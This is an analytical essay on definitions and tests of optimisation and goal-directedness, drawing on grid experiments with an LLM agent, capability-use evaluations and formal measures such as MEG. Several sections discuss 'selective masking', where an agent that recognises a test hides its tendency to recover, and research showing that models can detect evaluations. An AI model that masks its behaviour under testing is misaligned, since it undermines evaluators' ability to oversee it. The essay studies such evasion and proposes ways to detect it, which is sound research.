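In their grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues perturbed the language model GPT-OSS-20B in two ways, by altering the world it had to navigate and by altering its internal states.

The researchers first changed grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids for each change, they found no significant difference in the agent's performance. This is evidence of plasticity, since the agent reached the goal from different arrangements, but it is weaker evidence of persistence because the changes came before the agent set off.

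A key with no door to open, which the researchers placed in some grids, had more influence on the agent. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When one of two equally short routes to the goal had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key. The researchers suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. Someone who didn't know the agent's instructions could watch a few of its mistakes and conclude that it was trying to collect keys.

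The researchers then trained a small neural network to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The decoded map was right about the contents of roughly 70% to 75% of squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. An agent that heads confidently for the wrong square may therefore still be pursuing its goal, but with a poor idea of where it is.

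The decoded map is an imperfect guide to how the model represents the grid, though. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the agent's moves were right on the real grid, but only 82.5% were right on the decoded one. An accurate record of what the agent was acting on would presumably fit its moves better than the real grid does.

Reading a map from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its moves. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and a different move was right. A language model processes text in a series of layers. They first replaced activations in one layer at a time, trying three layers, and the model's move stayed the same in all 456 runs. When they changed every layer at once, the move always changed. As a check, they also swapped activations between grids that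 had the same right move, and the model's move didn't change in any of the 144 runs.

If the 456 runs were independent, an effect that occurred in more than about one run in 150 would probably have shown up. These layers may still play a part in the agent's choice. The paper attributes the result to information being spread across layers, so that when one layer changes, the original version survives elsewhere. As with the yeast that had a spare gene, the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that anything detected the change and corrected it.

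### Ability and willingness

To interpret a failure, a tester would like to know how well the agent could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this by testing the parts of a task separately. In one of their tasks, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several simulated blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would average several readings.

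The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block. They use its errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally carefully when building and then chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They compare its actual towers with the simulated ones and with towers built at random. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model has then achieved 1.5 cm of the 2 cm gain over random that its ability allows, or 75%. A model that measures badly can still score 100% if it fully uses the ability it has.

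Most of the eight models fell short of full use of their capabilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues also report that the decline in performance on longer inputs doesn't fully explain the shortfall. They ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

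Two of their other tasks involve perturbations. In one, the model has to build two towers of nearly equal height while each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. The score combines planning with coping with the random actions, so it doesn't measure recovery separately. In the other, a tower of 15 blocks collapses when it reaches a certain height, and the model can either rebuild it or give up. This is close to a simple perturbation test, and the researchers report that their main measure is consistent with such alternatives.

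The method helps separate inability from saving effort, two of the four reasons for seeing no return. It works less well for a model whose performance on the separate parts is a poor guide to its ability, because the estimate of ability also comes from behaviour. RETRACE makes a slightly different comparison. Its directed condition measures whether an agent can return to an earlier state, but the agent left to itself never had that state as its goal, so the difference between the two conditions doesn't measure how hard the agent was trying.

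### Recognising a test

Selective masking would also require an agent to tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that leading language models can often do this. It uses records of current safety evaluations and ordinary use to measure how reliably each model recognises an evaluation and how easily models recognise each evaluation. The second measure could help testers find which tests need to look more like everyday work. A model that recognises a test may still have nothing to lose by being exposed, and so may behave as it would anywhere else.

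### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether an agent masks its recovery. RETRACE comes closest to the conditions in which delay could matter, because its observation ends after at most ten steps, while the same agents had up to 50 steps in the experiment on complete tasks. Giving each agent its full allowance of steps after the push, and checking whether it finished the task by any route, would show how many apparent failures were slow or indirect successes. The household experiment follows each run to its end but records only success or failure, so it would miss a correction that did not change the result.

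The studies also don't compare how an agent responds to the same fault when it recognises a test and when it doesn't. A difference alone would not show masking, since the agent might be more careful in one setting. The researchers would also need evidence that the agent still tended towards the same goal in the runs where it seemed not to recover.

As a simpler first experiment, researchers could write small programs that correct at a known low gain or only outside a known deadband, mix them with programs that never correct, and give them all to testers who don't know which is which. The share of correcting programs that the testers missed would directly measure how often a perturbation test overlooks a real tendency to return.

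## Which definitions of optimisation are undermined

Masking counts against a definition of optimisation, and not just against tests based on it, if the definition would misclassify a masked optimiser even for someone who knew everything about the system. That knowledge would include what the system would do after any push and for how long. An experiment with programs of known gain wouldn't check this, because it would only count testers' mistakes.

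### Flint: arriving and staying

Flint's definition has no time limit, so late and gradual recovery both satisfy it. But it isn't obvious what it means for a system to tend towards its target set. One reader of his essay asked whether the system must reach the set or only get closer, and the answer matters for masked optimisers. Without noise, a system with a gain of 0.01 gets closer at every step but never arrives, because 0.99ⁿ is never zero. The system that has to be at its target by step 1,000 arrives, but gets no closer for 990 steps. To include both, we can require that the system eventually comes within any distance of the target, however small, and then stays within it.

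Staying at a goal matters because reaching it is easy with unlimited time. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) point out that in one or two dimensions even a random walk eventually reaches any goal, unless a boundary or a repelling force prevents it. Someone who turned at random at every street corner would eventually reach home, but wouldn't stay there.

Flint's suggestion of a tendency "up to time T" could reintroduce the tester's mistake. If someone treated T as the time by which a system must reach its target and set it at 500 steps, the system with a deadline at step 1,000 would fail the definition as well as the test.

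A deadband enlarges the target set. If every value inside the deadband is equally good, the definition is correct. It is less accurate when zero is the best value and the system tolerates errors only to save effort, because it distinguishes only between states inside and outside the target set and so can't rank 0 above 4.9.

Some readers wanted to rank states from better to worse instead. The worry is that any behaviour follows some ranking, so a rock in a box might count as an optimiser for whatever happens to it. One reply compared the size of the target set with the size of the basin. If nothing happens to the rock wherever someone puts it, every state is an equally good target, so the target set is as large as the basin and the degree of optimisation is zero. On this measure, a wide deadband makes a system a weaker optimiser. If the basin runs from −100 to 100, a band of ±5 takes up a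 twentieth of it and a band of ±50 takes up half. Nobody in the discussion had an equally simple measure for rankings.

### Where the system ends

Pre-absorption tests the definition in another way, because whether the baker's system meets it depends on what counts as part of that system. If the system is only the shelf, a missed delivery doesn't change its state, and the shelf stays full much as a capped bottle does. If the system includes the storeroom, the missed delivery moves it away from its usual state and the larger order brings it back. Flint wants to look at the whole physical system, so he should count the storeroom.

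However, if we can add variables freely, we can make almost anything look like an optimiser. One reader imagined adding dummy variables that always reset to zero after one step. If each can take ten values, adding ten of them makes the basin ten billion times larger but leaves the target set the same size. The system then seems to be an extremely powerful optimiser, although it does nothing useful that it didn't do before.

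Adding variables can also make a goal disappear. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas who lets molecules pass from right to left but not back. Suppose there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start in either chamber. There are then 100 bits of uncertainty about where the molecules are, and none remains once they are all on the left. The gas seems to have the goal of moving into the left chamber. But the demon's memory now records where each molecule started. If we include that memory in the system, the 100 bits are still there, and many starting states no longer lead to a few final ones.

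The same is true of the bakery. A full shelf has no trace of last week's missed delivery, but the storeroom does until the baker restocks it, and after that the supplier's accounts do. One of Flint's readers objected more generally that a closed physical system never goes from many possible states to few, because its entropy doesn't fall. This is a good objection to a definition that requires the *whole* system to converge, but it doesn't apply if only part of the world has to reach the target set, which is all that Flint's examples require.

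A workable rule might be to count a variable if perturbing it would eventually affect the outcome and the system tends to restore it. The storeroom meets both conditions. The supplier's old accounts fail because they keep their record permanently, and the dummy variables because they affect nothing. But this rule adds to Flint's definition, and applying it requires the observer to know quite a lot about the system in advance. Samengo goes further and concludes that observers create agents by deciding where to draw the agents' boundaries.

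### Objections about attractors, switches and speed

Another reader noticed that the perturbation clause in Flint's definition is redundant. Flint says that his optimising systems are what mathematicians call dynamical systems with attractors. Such a system returns to its attractor after any push that leaves it inside the basin of attraction, because the basin is defined as the set of states from which the system reaches the attractor.

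This is true if a push changes only the system's state. A push can also change the system's aim, as the salmon changed the cat's. We can describe that as a change of state too, by including the cat's interest in mice in its state, and then a cat that has lost interest has left the basin. On either description, a system that permanently drops its aim when pushed doesn't satisfy the definition. That seems right, because the system has no tendency to return.

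Selective masking is less clear-cut. A system that recovers as soon as the tester leaves has only delayed its recovery. If a system never recovers from pushes it takes for tests, the states that follow those pushes lie outside its basin. It still counts as an optimiser if it returns from most other pushes, but a tester whose pushes all land in these gaps in the basin will wrongly conclude that it isn't one.

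Flint counts a system as more robust if it withstands more kinds of push, but flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change that can turn a very capable optimiser into something that does nothing. One critic argued that you can't usefully say which pushes are small unless you already know which part of the system does the optimising. A related suggestion is that a system contains an optimiser if it withstands changes to the thing it works on but not changes to the part doing the work. The person who suggested this soon noticed that a well-designed program with spare servers would withstand both. The spare servers are redundant parts of the optimiser, so a tester who switched one off could conclude that it had played no part.

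One reply to the essay proposed replacing yes-or-no verdicts with scores for how quickly a system reaches its target set and how well it withstands pushes. This scoring penalises delay and spreading but rewards pre-absorption. A system that needs ten steps to return and starts at step 990 takes 100 times as long as one that starts at once, although both meet a deadline at step 1,000. A baker with a full storeroom gets the highest score because the shelf never empties. The scoring makes sense for a maintenance goal, but for an achievement goal with a deadline, it marks a system down for finishing later even when it finishes on time.

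### Optimisers that never return

The most serious objections to Flint's definition don't involve masking. One reader described a program that minimises a function by algebra. To minimise (x − 3)², for example, it works out the slope, 2(x − 3), sets it to zero and prints 3. The program seems to have optimised something, but it has no tendency to return to the answer, and will never restore it if someone overwrites it afterwards.

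Another reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which loses all interest once someone disturbs the pieces. It might guard the board very well, but no state with a piece out of place leads back to the right position, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

Flint could count the guard as an optimiser by including in the system the people who might disturb the board. The basin then contains states in which someone is reaching for a pawn, and the target set contains only states in which the board is intact and nobody is near it. The guard brings the room from the first kind of state to the second. A tester who moved the pawn and waited would see no recovery, but one who tried to reach it would see the guard intervene. It is harder to count the algebra program as an optimiser in this way, because it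 follows the same steps whatever happens around it. Someone could say that it converts many possible problems into correct answers, but then most working programs would qualify.

Some systems also satisfy the definition but don't seem to optimise anything. A metal bar evens out its temperature from almost any starting pattern. A black hole in the middle of a galaxy, an example credited to Ramana Kumar, tends to grow for many initial arrangements of stars. These cases suggest that the definition is too broad in some places and too narrow in others, but they don't show that masking undermines it. The definition gives the right answer for delay, spreading and most selective masking, and for pre-absorption if someone has drawn the system's boundary sensibly.

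### Heylighen's attractors and the creatures in Lenia

Heylighen's account sets no time limit for reaching an attractor, so a system that recovers late or gradually still satisfies it, as it does Flint's. Reserves raise the same question about boundaries for both accounts.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* applies his account to Lenia and is interesting mainly for how its patterns recover. Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the cells around it. Some patterns, called creatures, hold their shape as they travel across the grid. The team hid parts of the grid from four creatures, so that nearby cells had to update without that information. In each of ten layouts of hidden regions, they started every creature facing each of 360 directions and ran it for up to 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had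 designed them to. The fourth usually died on contact.

The team compared each creature's shape with a reference made from 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed pattern, and counted the creature as recovered if its average distance from the reference over five frames fell within the normal range. Its heading was free to change, and after some disturbances a creature regained its shape but travelled in nearly the opposite direction. A tester who tracked the heading would find a lasting displacement where one who tracked the shape would find a complete recovery. This is not a case of masking, because the attractor contains the same shape facing every way and a change of heading doesn't take the creature off target.

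The shape measure could mislead, because it sorts the active cells by value and ignores their positions. Two different arrangements with the same values would look identical. However, the team reports that the measure reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

The results also complicate the advice to push harder. A creature's heading changed a lot only when its shape became badly distorted and recovered slowly. The places on its body where a disturbance had this effect were next to places where the same disturbance killed it. The researchers think these disturbances took the creature close to the edge of its basin. If recovery also slows near the edge in other systems, a harder push could make a short test less likely to detect a return, even when the system survives.

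Heylighen's condition that the system is far from equilibrium (roughly, that it needs a continuing flow of energy) could help with pre-absorption, since a bottle cap uses no energy to stay on and a bakery uses a lot. But López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that persistence and a return to an attractor are not enough to make something an agent. A flame and a hurricane can both be stable, and both depend on a flow of energy. Among other things, they look for whether a system regenerates the structures that keep it going, which is close to asking whether anyone would mend the sea wall. This requirement is demanding, though, because many things that correct errors, such as thermostats, never repair themselves.

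### Measuring persistence

Lee and McShea measure how strongly a system shows persistence and plasticity, without trying to decide which systems have goals. They define persistence as how much more likely a system is to move towards the goal than away from it after a perturbation, compared with chance. They try out their measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical and a person following a heat gradient.

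Suppose a tester pushes the one-variable system with k = 0.01 away from its target by ten times the standard deviation of its noise. The system then moves towards the target in 54% of steps, compared with 50% for a random walk. The measure correctly shows a small bias, but the tester needs about 970 observations at that distance for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Using the size of each move as well as its direction would reduce that to about 620.

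If a system delays by drifting at random for 990 steps and then heads straight for the target for ten, it moves towards the target in 50.5% of all its steps. Its persistence is almost zero, even though it reaches the target every time. More observations won't change this, because 50.5% is the true figure. Lee and McShea explicitly assume that a system's goal-directed tendencies stay the same over time, and this system's don't, so the measure is unsuited to delay rather than wrong about it.

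Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity does better than their measure of persistence. It is based on how much longer a system's path becomes when it starts further from the goal, compared with a system that goes straight there. Without noise, the delayed system stands still and then takes the shortest path, so its plasticity is perfect if we measure the path by distance travelled, even though its persistence is near zero. This fits with what Lee and McShea suspect, that persistence and plasticity are partly independent.

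Reserves leave the persistence measure with very little data, because a shelf that never empties doesn't move towards or away from being full. The measure would work on the stock in the storeroom, because Lee and McShea intend it for any space of states, and their examples include the temperature of a house.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A tester can therefore change what the system's actions do without moving the system. If someone swapped the hot and cold taps, a person who wanted a warm bath would soon turn the other one, whereas a bottle cap would not change its behaviour if its effects changed.

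Like Flint's definition, this one doesn't specify how soon the system must adapt. If the deadline system's controls worked in reverse, it would reverse its moves at step 990, and a tester who left at step 500 would miss this. A baker whose order line stopped working would find another supplier, but perhaps not until the storeroom was half empty. The definition classifies both correctly, but a short test would misclassify them.

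A small change may also produce no response. Suppose a commuter's bus takes 30 minutes and the tram takes 31. Then a route change makes the bus take 32. Looking up the tram times would take her 10 minutes. For one journey, she is better off staying on the bus, but over twenty journeys the tram would save her 20 minutes. Whether she adapts depends on how many journeys are left, and a tester who changes the bus for one day will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care how long she travels. The deadband here is in her policy rather than in a variable. The definition can allow for it if we consider large and lasting changes as well as small ones.

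The result also depends on when the change happens. If someone connected an ordinary thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it wouldn't adapt, and would run the cooler when the room was cold. If the builder had known about the cooler beforehand, they would have designed the thermostat to switch on when the room was warm. So the thermostat counts as an agent if we include the process that designed it, but not if we start with the finished object. The definition handles slow adaptation well, but it can count the builder's foresight as adaptation.

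### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask how well we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is optimising a given utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For one decision with n options, the measure is

MEG = max over β of the average of log₂[n · π_β(d)]

where d is the option the system actually chooses, and π_β(d), the probability that the hypothesis gives it, is proportional to e^(βU(d)). The number β stands for how strongly the system favours good outcomes. At β = 0 every option has a probability of 1/n and the score is zero. The score rises as the hypothesis predicts the choices better than random guessing does.

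Suppose a push leaves a system two squares to the left of its target. It has four steps to get back, and at each step it can move one square left, stay put or move one square right. U is 1 if it ends on the target and 0 otherwise. One system moves right twice and then stays put, while another waits for two steps and then moves right twice.

Of the 3⁴ = 81 possible plans, ten end on the target. With a very large β, each of the ten has a probability of one tenth, so both systems score log₂(81/10), or 3.02 bits. Suppose instead that the tester watches only two steps and sets U to 1 if the system is on target by then. There are nine plans, and only moving right twice succeeds. The first system scores log₂ 9. The second has stayed put, which is less likely under any positive β than under random guessing, so the best fit is β = 0.

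| System | Score over four steps (bits) | Score over two steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at once | 3.02 | 3.17 |
| Waits, then moves | 3.02 | 0 |

If β can be negative, the second system scores 0.17 bits over two steps, because the hypothesis that it is *avoiding* the target fits its behaviour slightly better than random choice does.

These scores are all strictly correct. Being on target after two steps is a different goal from being there after four, and the waiting system doesn't have the two-step goal. But its score of zero doesn't show that it has no goal of reaching the target. Someone has to choose the time span for the measure, and a poor choice affects the score even if the tester knows exactly what the system does at every step.

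A reserve also leads to a score of zero. If the shelf stays full for two steps whatever the baker does, all nine plans are equally good and no value of β predicts one better than another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases. A mouse in a maze without cheese scores zero however it behaves, so the score can't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. A tester can avoid misreading a zero by first working out the highest possible score. The waiting system's zero is evidence about its behaviour because it could have scored up to 3.17, whereas the baker's is not, because zero was the only score available.

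Selective masking causes more trouble because the system is responding to another agent, the tester. The same paper gives the example of two mice in a maze. If one sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the other mouse expects it to do, and so on. According to the paper, the usual methods for such problems need calculation that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The simple form of the measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically, so it could score a bluff as a lack of interest.

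### Viability over a chosen time

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, use a slightly different measure, namely how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it to keep existing. They define viability as the negative of the system's entropy after a time τ, so a system is more viable if it is likely to be in one of a few states. The value of the information is the system's viability minus what its viability would have been if someone had scrambled the connection between the system and its surroundings at the start.

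Suppose an animal has enough fat for ten days and knows which of two valleys has food. If its knowledge is scrambled, it has an even chance of going to the wrong valley, where it will eventually starve. Suppose also that a living body has one possible arrangement and a dead body has 1,024 equally likely ones, so the arrangement of a dead body has ten bits of uncertainty.

On day 20, an animal with its knowledge intact is alive and has an entropy of zero. If its knowledge is scrambled, uncertainty about whether it is alive adds one bit, and half the time there are ten more bits, so the entropy is 1 + 5 = 6 bits and the information is worth 6 bits. On day 5, every animal is alive either way, so the information is worth nothing.

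Measuring the animals' fat as well would help, but much less when there are many valleys. With two valleys, half of the animals with scrambled knowledge are fat on day 5 and half are thin, which adds one bit of entropy. With a thousand valleys, nearly all of them are thin and halfway to starving, but the difference falls to about 0.01 bits because entropy measures only how varied the states are. The animals' average weight would show the difference clearly.

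The measure depends on the choice of τ. If τ is shorter than the time the reserve lasts, the value is misleading even to someone who knows everything about the animal. If τ is very long, every animal is dead by then, so the measure is informative only for times between the two. It also does not capture goals other than staying intact. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies has achieved its goal, but its viability after a month is zero.

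### Looking at the computation inside

The critic who raised the off switch preferred to define optimisation by what a system computes, for instance by whether it plans towards a goal using abstract ideas. Masking would hardly matter under this definition. A chess player who thinks for an hour before moving is planning, and so is one who has decided to play badly because someone is testing her. The definition also covers a more extreme case than the oven, a planner whose commands never reach its motors.

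However, it excludes some things that people call optimisers. Evolution doesn't plan, as the critic admitted, and the square-root program follows a slope without any abstraction. Someone would also have to recognise planning from a system's internals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that this may be impossible in general, since different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different means. For example, a mouse might seek cheese by looking for something yellow, without any idea of cheese. The paper also cites research suggesting that mice represent their progress through a task rather than the goal itself.

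To support this, the researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because the networks were tiny and the program was given only raw weights and had to find a pattern common to separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues had an easier problem, because they studied a single working model. They could decode a rough map from its activations. Internal evidence may therefore be useful for a system that researchers know well, even if no general goal detector is possible.

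### Goals relative to a model

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that goal-directedness is only a matter of how well a formal model fits. If so, there is no one correct description of what the mouse wants. It could be described as wanting this cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A perturbation test that swaps the cheese for an olive can rule out some of these descriptions, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

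On this view, someone who watches a masked optimiser for ten steps and finds no goal has accurately reported that a model with a goal didn't fit those steps any better than a model without one. That avoids a false verdict, but it makes masking hard to describe, because masking implies that the observer missed something. The paper seems meant to allow for this, since it says that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

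Prediction can supply much of what is missing. Over 500 steps, a few runs are enough to distinguish the system with k = 0.01 from one with no gain. A model that attributes a goal to the system will then have predicted clearly better, whatever one thinks goals are. Samengo makes a similar point with a Maxwell's demon that doesn't work at weekends. Someone who thinks that the gas "wants" to shrink will predict wrongly every weekend unless their model includes the day of the week. Two models may each be useful for their own purposes, but one that predicts correctly only on weekdays isn't as good as one that predicts correctly all week.

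The table shows why each approach can give a misleading result. "Test" means that the definition is right, but a tester with limited time or poorly chosen pushes reaches the wrong result. "Time span" means that the definition requires choosing a time span, and a bad choice makes the result misleading even with complete knowledge.

| Definition or measure | Delay | Spreading | Pre-absorption | Selective masking |
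|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to reach a target set and stay there | Test | Test | Test, if the system includes the reserve | Test, if it returns from most other pushes |
| Goals as attractors | Test | Test | Test, if the system includes the reserve | Test, if it returns from most other pushes |
| Persistence compared with chance | The measure, which assumes steady tendencies | Test | Test, if it tracks the reserve | Test, through the choice of pushes |
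| Adapting when actions have different effects | Test | Test | Test | Test, if other changes make it adapt |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | Time span | Time span | Time span | The model, if it leaves out the tester |
| Viability after a chosen time | Time span | Time span | Time span, and too little weight on low reserves | Test, if the system notices the scrambling |
| Planning inside the system | Reading the internals | Reading the internals | Reading the internals | Reading the internals |
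| Fit to a formal model | Too short a record | Too short a record | A model without the reserve | A model without the tester |
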